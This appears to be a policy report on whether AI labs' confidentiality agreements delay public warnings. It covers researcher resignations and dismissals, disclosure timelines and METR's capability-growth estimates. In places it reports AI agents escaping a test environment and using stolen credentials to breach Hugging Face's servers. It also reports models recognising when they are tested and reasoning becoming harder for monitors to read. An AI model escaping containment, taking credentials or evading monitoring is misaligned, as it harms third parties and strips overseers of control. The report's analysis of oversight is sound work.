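Brundage's later publications fit that distinction. In his resignation essay he wrote that no frontier lab, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. In March 2025 he publicly accused OpenAI of rewriting the history of its release of GPT-2, an early language model. He later founded an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies. He gained the freedom to criticise and to propose policies, but he didn't publish scores from unreleased models.

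Brundage left on friendly terms. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute his statement about readiness, and said the company had offered to support his outside work with funding, credits for using its models and early access to new ones. OpenAI moved the rest of his team to other groups. He gave up a senior job but had no public fight with the company over equity or leaks.

Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI in September 2025, made a harsher complaint, telling colleagues that the economic research team was under growing pressure to act as the company's advocate, WIRED reported. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, so research on how AI affects jobs is one way to tell how close AGI is. If a company discourages unwelcome findings from such research, the public loses evidence about AGI even when nobody invokes an NDA.

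### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 7 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned. He accused the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Within two days the post had more than 115 million views.

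Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. He believed Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing anyway because they trusted themselves more than their rivals.

These claims are about what colleagues believe, and two of those colleagues backed him up while still employed at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making it reliably do what people intend). Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

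Hubinger and Marks said this while Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, which gave them a strong financial reason to keep quiet. Their posts are good evidence that Anthropic's staff can voice extreme fears in public. They weren't alone. Nolan notes that more than 1,300 employees across frontier labs had signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

None of this revealed how capable Anthropic's unreleased models were. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan comes closest to disclosing a fact about the company's work, but it is partly a judgement about what counts as a plan. His estimate of extinction risk isn't strong evidence of secret knowledge. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 10% chance of humanity losing control of advanced AI with similarly severe results.

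Coxon said a little about the models in an interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, describing their recognising that someone was testing them as "just a daily fact" of the work. Labs had already published examples of that behaviour, so he was confirming how common it was. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that the race would push it to cut corners later. He may therefore have had no broken rule to report, and most whistleblower laws require one.

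Coxon left after four months, and told Mills that Anthropic's shares start vesting after six months. At the median pay for Anthropic engineers that Gitau and colleagues cite, six months of equity would be worth about $139,000 when granted. If the first instalment covered six months' work, he could have collected about that much by staying two more months, and more if the shares had risen. His actual pay may have been quite different.

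The sacrifice helped his credibility, since he could say he no longer gained from exaggerating what Anthropic had built. But he still owns equity in OpenAI, which was planning its own listing, so he has some reason to want OpenAI to do well, although he criticised both companies.

Days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that AI development needed to slow down, as did Altman and Elon Musk, according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Coxon went further than his original post when he testified to the New York City Council on 5 October, saying it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control" of AI on the current path.

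At the same hearing, Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked each of the companies' representatives to quantify the worst-case risk. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer declined to give a number and said that even a 1% chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable. Hubinger had volunteered a number on social media a month earlier, so an employee speaking personally can be more open than one sent to speak for the company.

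*NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reported that Menin also invited current and former employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially". Even if the council keeps a witness's name secret, it can't cancel the witness's contract. New York's whistleblower law covers reports to elected local bodies, but it is doubtful whether that would help a researcher employed in California.

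### Which DeepMind departures were about safety?

Mills mentioned in passing that other researchers, particularly from Google, had resigned over safety, and linked to a June story, Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), which describes a competition for talent. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper behind the design of modern language models, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion in a deal to hire Shazeer and part of the team at Character.ai, a chatbot company. Kahn's *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* (2026) also treats the June departures as a sign that the lab was falling behind its rivals. Moving to a competitor to build more powerful AI is not a resignation over safety, so the story does not support Mills' claim.

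Alex Turner, a safety researcher whose departure became public in July, quit in protest over Google's agreement with the Pentagon, not over progress toward AGI. Kanchwala reports in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* that Turner thought the agreement lacked safeguards against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He had spent months pressing for stricter terms. About 600 Google employees had reportedly opposed the deal, so his objection was hardly a secret when he left.

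Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, who both resigned in September, fit the description better. Kanchwala reported in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* that Chughtai warned that AI progress might be outpacing alignment research, and that Engels said advanced systems could cause serious harm within five years. Like Coxon, they talked about where the technology was heading, and their warnings don't depend on any unpublished Google result.

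### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni became public on 1 October 2026. All three worked on safety at the company, and two of them regularly dealt with outside experts. None of them had resigned in protest or announced that AGI was near.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

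Korbak and Balesni also studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers or acts. On 1 September, The Information published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that raised concerns about this kind of monitoring. Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking the information and said they didn't know who had. They did so in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies dated a week after the dismissals.

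Each of them described a different situation:

- **Korbak** said OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that it was firing him over the way he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, and that he tried to follow them as they stood.
- **Wang** said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.
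- **Balesni** had been trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable, which meant talking to people outside OpenAI. The letter says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

In its first statement, OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Wall Street Journal reported an allegation that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety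 team members*). OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

After the letter appeared, OpenAI repeated that a "thorough investigation" had found breaches of "clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

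OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled, who received it, or which policy each broke. If METR was the organisation in the Wall Street Journal's report, OpenAI would need to explain how its contact for METR's investigation had exceeded his role. Wang's account does not involve METR, so it is also unclear why OpenAI dismissed all three together. The letter mentions a rumour about a shared memo at board level, which the researchers say nobody at OpenAI raised with them.

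Employers rarely publish the details of a dismissal, and a full public explanation from OpenAI might repeat the sensitive information. But the company could still give the three a written explanation in private. By Korbak's account, he didn't get one.

The researchers may be leaving things out too. They are defending their reputations, and people who have broken a rule often believe they followed its spirit. "Clear policies" and policies "developed in real time" could both be accurate if OpenAI had clear general rules on sensitive information but unsettled ones for working with METR. Without the documents, we can't tell who is right.

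Balesni's account closely resembles Aschenbrenner's from two years earlier. Each says he removed the sensitive parts of documents before sharing them with outsiders, and believed that colleagues did the same. If they are telling the truth, an OpenAI researcher can't safely rely on their own judgement of what is confidential, because the company may disagree later. A careful researcher would therefore share less, even of the material that no contract protects.

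Wang similarly wrote that anyone still there who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". Korbak and colleagues said former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and asked OpenAI to set out clearly how its staff may work with outside organisations. It is hard to tell how widespread that fear is, since frightened employees are unlikely to say so publicly.

The three lost their jobs, and a guard escorted Korbak out of the building. The letter does not mention equity, but they probably lost any unvested shares.

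### Forecasts get out, but scores and methods don't

| Who | General claim | Specific non-public fact | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | AGI by 2027 is plausible | An AGI planning date in an internal document | Job, and equity at risk |
| Right to Warn signers | Labs can't all be relied on to share risks | A GPT-4 test that went ahead before a safety review | Risk of retaliation; six hid their names |
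| Saunders | AGI is possible within three years | Past security holes that exposed GPT-4 to theft | None known from testifying |
| Brundage | No lab is ready for AGI | None | A senior job, given up voluntarily |
| Coxon | Humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI | None about unreleased models | All his Anthropic equity |
| Hubinger and Marks | AI could kill everyone | No plan yet for aligning superintelligence | None known |
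| Korbak, Wang and Balesni | Frontier models are getting harder to monitor | Little beyond what OpenAI had said publicly | Jobs |

Nobody in the table published an unreleased model's test score or explained how to train one. But Kokotajlo and Saunders went beyond forecasts and fears to reveal specific failures, one in a safety process and the other in security. Those facts help the public decide whether to trust a lab with AGI, but they don't show how close the lab is to building it.

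Coxon, Hubinger and Marks made some of the most alarming statements on record, and Anthropic is not known to have punished any of them. OpenAI gave the handling of information as its reason for both sets of dismissals. The dismissed researchers suspect that this was an excuse. A broad confidentiality rule would make such an excuse easy to find, because people who work with outsiders will often have shared something a company could object to. Comparing the dismissed researchers with any colleagues who shared similar material and kept their jobs would help show whether the suspicion is right, but only OpenAI has those records.

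All of these people also spoke under their own names, except the anonymous signers. Anyone who secretly gave a benchmark score to a journalist or regulator would be missing from the table. The table probably also over-represents people with good alternatives. Aschenbrenner, Brundage and Kokotajlo all went on to start their own organisations, but a junior engineer with a mortgage and a work visa might have weighed the risks differently.

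### Would insiders reveal more without the contracts?

The Right to Warn signers blamed confidentiality agreements for their silence. The Astra article offers some support for that explanation, because someone revealed a technical method but only anonymously, which suggests they feared the consequences.

However, several of these insiders didn't want technical details to come out. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that the labs guarded their methods far too loosely and that China could steal them. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the Astra leak "undermined our own work" on getting companies to limit designs that are hard to monitor. They didn't explain how, but a lab that hears a rival benefited from such a design may feel pressure to copy it. Coxon objected to the race itself, and publishing a better training method would probably speed it up.

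That reasoning explains the silence about methods better than the silence about scores, which don't help anyone copy a model. A leaked score could still make the race worse by showing rivals how far behind they are, but it would also be the best evidence for an insider trying to convince the public that AGI is close. Such an insider would have good reason to publish the score if the contract allowed it, so contracts are probably a bigger obstacle to disclosing scores than to disclosing methods.

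Some insiders may also have had no decisive secret to disclose. Saunders based his forecast on a result that OpenAI had announced, and Brundage didn't need to look at an unreleased model to see that the world wasn't ready. Their inside experience may have made them more confident in conclusions that outsiders had already reached.

In 2024 OpenAI released most former staff from their non-disparagement terms, but we can't use this to tell these explanations apart, because it didn't change the confidentiality agreements or any personal reluctance to help rivals.

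Timing gives insiders another reason not to leak a score. Labs usually publish results when they release a model, so if a release is coming, a leak might make the score public only a few months early. The researcher would risk a lawsuit and perhaps a career for that. Someone who expects AGI within a year or two might think a few months' warning was worth the risk, but none of the people who spoke under their own names leaked a score.

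## Have confidentiality agreements delayed public warning of capability jumps?

None of the best-documented cases proves that a confidentiality agreement delayed a warning about a capability jump. Proof would need four parts:

1. An insider knew about the jump before the public did.
2. The insider wanted to warn people outside the company.
3. The agreement stopped them, and they would have spoken without it.
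4. The public learned of the jump later than it would have if they had spoken.

Almost any frontier model meets the first condition, because it exists inside a lab before its release. The second and third require evidence of what someone intended, ideally written at the time, such as a draft warning or a lawyer's advice to stay quiet. The fourth depends on what would have happened without the agreement. If an insider would have gone to a newspaper a week before the launch, the agreement delayed the warning by a week, even if the lab had been using the model for half a year.

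An agreement that worked perfectly would leave no public trace, so the lack of a proven case is only weak evidence that agreements do no harm. But a model's scores are no longer secret once the lab publishes them, so a former employee could probably now say that they wanted to warn people about GPT-4 in 2022 and that their contract stopped them. The Right to Warn signers came close to saying this in 2024, but they blamed their agreements in general terms and did not name a specific capability jump.

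### Five cases with dates

| Model or result | Known inside the lab | First leak or press report | Official disclosure | Who set the timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training ended in August 2022 | Early February 2023, when the press reported that Microsoft's Bing would use it | 14 March 2023, on release | OpenAI |
| Reasoning work reported as Q* (disputed) | By November 2023, if the reports are right | 22 November 2023 | 12 September 2024, on the release of o1 | Leakers, then OpenAI |
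| OpenAI's maths olympiad gold | July 2025 | The company's own announcement | 19 July 2025, months before any planned release | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | By March 2026 | March 2026, through Anthropic's own mistake | Existence in March 2026, results in April | Accident, then Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | Before September 2026 | 1 September 2026, on the method | 3 September 2026, on release | The press for the method, OpenAI for the rest |

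GPT-4 had the longest gap between the end of training and release that we can date with confidence. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card that it had been testing and improving GPT-4 since training finished in August 2022. It released the model about seven months later, on 14 March 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*). GPT-4 was a large jump in capability, scoring around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor had scored around the bottom 10% (OpenAI, 2023, *GPT-4 Technical Report*).

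OpenAI spent six months of that gap fine-tuning the model for safety and ease of use, according to Fortune (2023). An employee who announced the scores in October 2022 would have broken their contract, but it isn't clear that any employee wanted to. The release plan alone explains the delay well enough.

The public waited much longer to learn of a lapse in a safety process involving GPT-4. Microsoft's early test in India took place in 2022, and Kokotajlo's complaint about it appeared in June 2024, at least 17 months later. The lapse doesn't count as a capability jump. A product launch normally ends the secrecy around a model's abilities, but no similar event forces a company to reveal its mistakes.

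Q* is the only one of the five cases in which insiders reportedly tried to warn anyone about a capability jump. In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman, Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. Its sources connected the letter to a project called Q*, whose model could solve some school-level maths problems. Reuters had not seen the letter. A source told The Verge that the board never received one and that research progress played no part in Altman's removal. Altman later called the story an "unfortunate leak" without confirming its details. Press reports have since linked Q* to o1, the reasoning model OpenAI released in September 2024.

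If the researchers did write the letter, they took their warning to the board, which their contracts allowed. Journalists had the story within days, so OpenAI's confidentiality rules did not keep the project's existence secret. For nearly ten months, though, outsiders had only a code name and a disputed letter, and could not tell whether the advance was real. Then OpenAI published results showing that o1 solved about three-quarters of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US maths olympiad, compared with about an eighth for its predecessor. Publishing test results from 2023 might have settled the argument sooner, although nobody outside OpenAI knows how good they were.

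In July 2025, days after the International Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached a gold-medal score, and that it would not release a model this good at maths for several months. Google DeepMind announced its own gold two days later. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, pointed out that his lab had waited, as the organisers had asked, so the complaint about OpenAI was that it had told the public too soon.

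Mythos Preview's existence became public in March 2026 because Anthropic accidentally exposed its own data, so employee contracts did not affect the timing. Before releasing the model, the company published detailed benchmark results and evidence of a large jump in its hacking skills. Charnock and colleagues treat this as a sign that such disclosure is practical. Anthropic also revealed that staff using the model had become four times as productive on average, which outsiders could not have worked out.

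The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* came closest to an unauthorised technical warning. It described a technique that improved the model but made less of its reasoning visible. Chivers (2026) explained the general idea in *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* the day after the launch. A model can reason faster in a denser internal form than in written English, but its reasoning is then harder for people to follow.

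The article appeared only two days before the official launch, and OpenAI was already promoting Astra's skills in coding and computer use. Readers would soon have learned of the safety concern anyway, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, has nearly 30 pages on how well people can monitor the model.

Korbak and colleagues worried about this kind of design, yet they wrote that the leak had undermined their work. The case therefore fails the second condition for the only insiders whose views we know. An earlier public debate might have been more useful, since OpenAI had presumably chosen the technique long before the launch. But a researcher could not have started one without revealing what the company was building.

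### Labs advertise progress, and secrets leak anyway

A company trying to build AGI has good reasons to tell people when it thinks it is getting close. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing for Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. Reporters gave different accounts of what OpenAI itself claimed about the model. Franzen wrote that OpenAI thought Astra likely marked the onset of AGI. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, reported a claim that it "meaningfully approximates" AGI. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, wrote that OpenAI wasn't officially calling the model AGI, though Brockman personally thought "we're there".

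Labs have reason to publicise their progress, because strong results bring them customers, recruits and investors. OpenAI, for example, reported in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems. An insider who wants the public to hear about a high score may therefore only have to wait.

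Labs have much less reason to publish a training method, a failed safeguard or evidence that AI is speeding up their own research. Their advertising can also make sincere warnings harder to recognise. When a company's president announces the AGI era at a product launch, readers may reasonably discount an employee who says much the same thing.

Leaks or press reports came before official disclosure in four of the five cases in the table. That share overstates how often secrets get out, because the table can't include secrets that never leaked and never became products. But these cases do show that confidentiality agreements often fail to hide a model's existence. The agreements seem to do better at protecting the evidence an outsider would need to judge how good the model is.

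### What a few months of delay can hide

The harm from a delay depends partly on how fast AI is improving. A common way to measure this is to track METR's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that METR predicts a model will complete half the time.

METR estimates a model's time horizon by first paying professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and averaging the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on each task several times and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the model's predicted chance of success is 50%.

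METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long GPT-5 worked. Models usually finish much faster than people do.

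In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the same rate held inside the labs, a model that was L months ahead of the public ones would have a longer horizon by this factor:

growth = 2^(L/3.6)

The factor is about 1.8 after three months and about 3.2 after six. The table compares this with two slower rates that METR (2026) published in January, one for models released since 2023 and one for its full series, which starts in 2019.

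| Months of delay | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 196.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 | 1.8 times | 1.6 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 | 3.2 times | 2.6 times | 1.9 times |
| 7 | 3.8 times | 3.1 times | 2.1 times |
| 12 | 10.1 times | 6.9 times | 3.6 times |

A seven-month gap between training and release, like GPT-4's, would hide far more progress today than it did in 2023. The length of tasks that models can complete roughly doubles in seven months at the long-run rate and nearly quadruples at the latest rate.

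Kinniment and colleagues found that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. A model three months further along the trend would reach about 48 hours, and one six months along would reach about 86 hours, or more than two working weeks. A legislator who hears about a model six months late is responding to a system with less than a third of that model's horizon.

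The arithmetic depends on the trend holding inside the labs, but METR publishes time horizons only for models that are already public, so internal progress could be faster or slower. Unlike most real work, the tasks also have clear instructions and answers a computer can check, so a 48-hour horizon wouldn't mean a model could replace an employee for a week.

Errors in the human completion times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis that allowed for uncertainty in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10% change in the 3.6-month doubling time would put six-month growth between about 2.9 and 3.6 times. The doubling time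 could also change if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, but this possible bias remains untested.

These factors reflect the whole delay between a lab's discovery and the public's. Measuring the harm done by a confidentiality agreement means counting only the extra delay it causes as L. If an insider would have announced Astra's abilities two days before the launch, L is two days and the growth is about 1%. If a worried researcher would have published a score six months early, L is six months and the growth is the full factor of 3.2.

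### The dates of OpenAI's 2026 agent incidents

Safety incidents are a separate test because a lab gains little from announcing them. Two letters to Altman from members of Congress show when OpenAI disclosed the incidents of mid-2026. Casar (2026) gave the internal dates, and Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) gave the date of the first disclosure.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first breach |
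|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents first breach OpenAI's internet boundary | 0 |
| 27 June | OpenAI's security systems flag suspicious activity | 32 |
| 5 July | The systems flag it again | 40 |
| 21 July | OpenAI first discloses that its models hacked Hugging Face | 56 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish detailed reports | 92 |

OpenAI therefore told the public eight weeks after the first breach, but only 16 days after the second warning. The delay should be counted from when somebody at the company understood what was happening, and an automated flag doesn't prove that anyone did. Taking a few weeks to investigate would be normal after a security breach. The full account took another five weeks, and Casar complained that the incident was far larger than the first disclosure suggested.

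OpenAI may have known about another part of the affair for longer. Outside researchers made it public after the August reports and suggested that OpenAI had learned of it by June and taken steps to stop it. If they are right, OpenAI knew about two months or more before the public did. Blumenthal asked the company when it had found out and why it had not disclosed it.

Blumenthal also quoted a remark that Time magazine attributed to an OpenAI staff member, who said that the affair felt like a big warning shot to outsiders, but that internally "related incidents have been happening for a while". The letter does not name the person or explain what "related" covers, which could range from trivial rule-breaking to serious breaches.

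If the remark is accurate, at least one employee knew of a pattern that the public did not know about. METR had listed as an open question whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. According to Casar, METR's investigators could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, so they could not check the events of May. An employee with the right access might have answered the question in a few sentences, but the details would have been confidential.

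The incidents meet the first condition of the test, and the public clearly learned late. The other conditions are harder to establish. We don't know whether the person quoted by Time had wanted to speak earlier, or whether a contract stopped them. OpenAI could also have disclosed the earlier incidents itself, since its agreements with staff can prevent employees, but not the company, from publishing its information.

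### What changed when METR saw Anthropic's data

The best evidence that secrecy affects public understanding comes from METR's investigation of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The company let METR interview staff and examine metrics from its training process, scores for internal models, and forecasts of a future model's metrics. In return, Anthropic could remove non-public information from the published version.

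METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose which of them relied on redacted evidence.

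METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that the public models alone could support a less alarming interpretation, in which Mythos was a one-off jump and the underlying pace had not changed. That interpretation became hard to defend once Anthropic's internal models were included.

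METR's report quickly changed forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict when AI will be good enough that a company would rather keep its automated researchers than a team of the best human ones. Before the report, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had put a 50% chance on it happening before 2029. Five days after the report, all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slowed development. Davidson (2026) also moved to shorter timelines in *Updates from METR report*, writing that AI was "already much better at AI research than I had realized".

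Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, follows lab employees' public warnings closely and had expected rapid progress for years. Those warnings, including the July letter from lab staff, had not persuaded him that 2027 was likely, but the summary of a lab's internal data did.

Mowshowitz, by contrast, thought nobody should have found the report surprising, because people with inside information were "already shouting from the rooftops" that progress was fast and the situation grim. He is right that the general warning was public, so the agreements did not prevent it. But lab employees also have reasons to exaggerate, and outsiders could not check their claims because the agreements kept employees from sharing the evidence that would have made the warning convincing.

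It is harder to say how much time the public lost. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold in a system card published about six weeks before METR's report, so some of the news was already public. METR also spent months on its analysis, and no employee could have leaked that analysis before METR produced it. An employee could have leaked the internal scores, but a few scores without METR's interpretation might not have changed the forecasts as much.

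The contract that shaped the published report was METR's agreement to accept redactions in exchange for access, not the confidentiality agreements that employees accept in exchange for a job. Both protect much the same information, so the public would have had another way to get it if employees had no duty of confidentiality. But Anthropic would probably have shown its staff less if it expected them to publish what they saw.

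### Other reasons for the silence

Release plans explain much of the delay in the cases with known dates, and they can also affect when outside testers publish their results. METR sometimes starts measuring a model before launch, but its policy is to publish a time horizon once the model is public and the estimate is sound. A full evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks.

Insiders may also not recognise a jump. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret it as a whole. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using. A single employee, who may see only a few results, will often know less than either group. They might reasonably delay a public warning to wait for another test, rather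 than because of their contract.

Experts can read the same evidence differently even after publication. Anthropic judged in August that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its progress. Mowshowitz reported that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the November report as a sign that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. A researcher who had told a newspaper in August that Anthropic had crossed the threshold might have been early, wrong or using a different definition.

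Hubinger and Marks published very alarming opinions about AI while working at Anthropic, shortly before it listed its shares, but kept its test results to themselves. Confidentiality, or a sincere belief that the results should stay secret, explains that combination better than loyalty to a friend's company or a wish to protect the value of their shares. Both are plausible reasons for silence, but they should lead an employee to avoid criticism as well as leaks.

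That belief may be common, because there are good security arguments for it. Charnock and colleagues warn that news of a lab shifting computing power to its internal models could push competitors to do the same. Details of safeguards could help attackers or a misaligned model get around them. Horne reported that Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, so an early description of how it broke into systems could itself have been dangerous.

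Governments can also ask companies to stay silent. Officials might want time to fix a vulnerability or pursue a criminal investigation before the public hears about it, and outsiders couldn't tell that delay from one the company chose. There is little sign of this in the 2026 incidents. Casar asked OpenAI whether it had shared information with law enforcement or any other government agency, and wrote that its response named none. But such requests can themselves be confidential, so we can't rule them out in other cases.

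These causes also combine. A researcher might be 60% sure that a result is a real jump, expect the company to announce it within four months, and worry about helping a competitor. Those reasons already weaken the case for speaking, and the contract adds the risk of a lawsuit. If the researcher stays quiet, the contract is not the only cause, but cancelling it might still change the decision.

### Did criticism rise after OpenAI released its former staff?

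OpenAI released most former staff from their non-disparagement terms in May 2024, which looks like a natural experiment. If the agreements had been holding back warnings, we should expect more warnings after the release. Prominent criticism did follow. The Right to Warn letter and *Situational Awareness* came out within two weeks, Saunders testified to the Senate in September, and Brundage published his essay in October.

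Jacob Hilton is the clearest example of someone the release could have affected. He signed the Right to Warn letter after OpenAI freed him from the exit terms he had signed. But Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner had refused to sign those terms, so OpenAI's memo cannot explain why they spoke. Four of the letter's signers still worked at the company and had no exit agreement.

The criticism had also begun before the release. On 17 May, six days before the memo, Jan Leike publicly accused OpenAI of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. He had just resigned as co-leader of the company's superalignment team. Vox's first article appeared the same day. Within a week, the scandal over the agreements made former employees angry, gave them journalists to talk to and forced OpenAI to drop the terms. Any of these could have caused a rise in criticism.

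A better test would be to count critical statements by former OpenAI staff before and after May 2024, and compare the change with that at a lab that kept its terms. Anthropic is a poor control because it renounced its clauses only two months later. Google DeepMind might be better, but outsiders don't know exactly what its agreements forbid. The number of people leaving OpenAI and the press's interest in them also changed during 2024, so a raw count could rise even if each former employee was no more willing to speak.

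Even a perfect count would mostly measure opinions, because OpenAI kept its confidentiality agreements in force.

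## What do studies of secrecy agreements in other industries show?

Changes in state law are a better test of what people say once secrecy agreements loosen than OpenAI's release of its former staff from such agreements. After the #MeToo movement exposed how companies had used NDAs to hide sexual harassment, three US states stopped employers from using employment contracts to conceal certain kinds of unlawful conduct at work. California's law took effect on 1 January 2019, New Jersey's on 18 March 2019 and Illinois's on 1 January 2020. All three still protected trade secrets, so workers became free to describe misconduct but not technical results.

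### What workers said about their employers

Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, analysed about 3.65 million reviews that current and former employees posted about their employers on Glassdoor between January 2015 and June 2021. The researchers couldn't see which reviewers had signed an NDA, so they used a survey of 33,000 workers to estimate how common NDAs were in each industry. The estimates ranged from 41% in construction to 70% in professional, scientific and technical services.

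Within the three states, the study measured how much further ratings fell in industries where NDAs were common than in those where they were less common. This removes the effect of statewide changes that applied equally to every industry, such as new rules on harassment training. The study then subtracted the same difference in the other states, which removes national trends in particular industries. It estimated that the laws lowered ratings by about 0.16 stars, or 4.7% of the average rating, in an industry with average NDA use.

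The final paper, published in PNAS in 2026, put the fall at about 6%, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026).

| Outcome | Change after the laws | Version of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Average employer rating | Down about 6% | 2026 |
| Mentions of harassment | Up 24% | 2026 |
| Length of the "Cons" section | Up about 8% | 2026 |
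| Length of the "Pros" section | No change | 2026 |
| Hidden job titles on negative reviews | Down 23% | 2022 draft |
| Sexual harassment charges filed with the federal government | Up 26% | 2022 draft |
| Workplace safety inspections prompted by complaints | Up 43%, not statistically significant | 2022 draft |

The contrast between "Pros" and "Cons" is good evidence that the agreements had suppressed criticism in particular, because reviewers who had become more talkative would have written more of both. Worse behaviour by employers could also have produced more complaints, but deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in an early draft, *Non Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, that workplace safety improved after states limited NDAs.

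The size of the effect is less certain. When Sockin and colleagues simply compared NDA-heavy industries in the three states with the same industries elsewhere, ratings fell by only 1.2%. They argue that this figure is too low because the three states also passed other laws that made workplaces better. Their argument is reasonable, but the larger estimate is reliable only if nothing else disproportionately affected NDA-heavy industries in those states, and the period includes the first year of the pandemic.

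Sockin and colleagues attribute 20% to 30% of the changes in ratings and hidden job titles to news coverage of NDAs, which peaked around the time the laws passed. The scandal over the film producer Harvey Weinstein had a similar but temporary effect more than a year before the first law. This supports the suspicion that publicity caused some of the criticism of OpenAI after May 2024.

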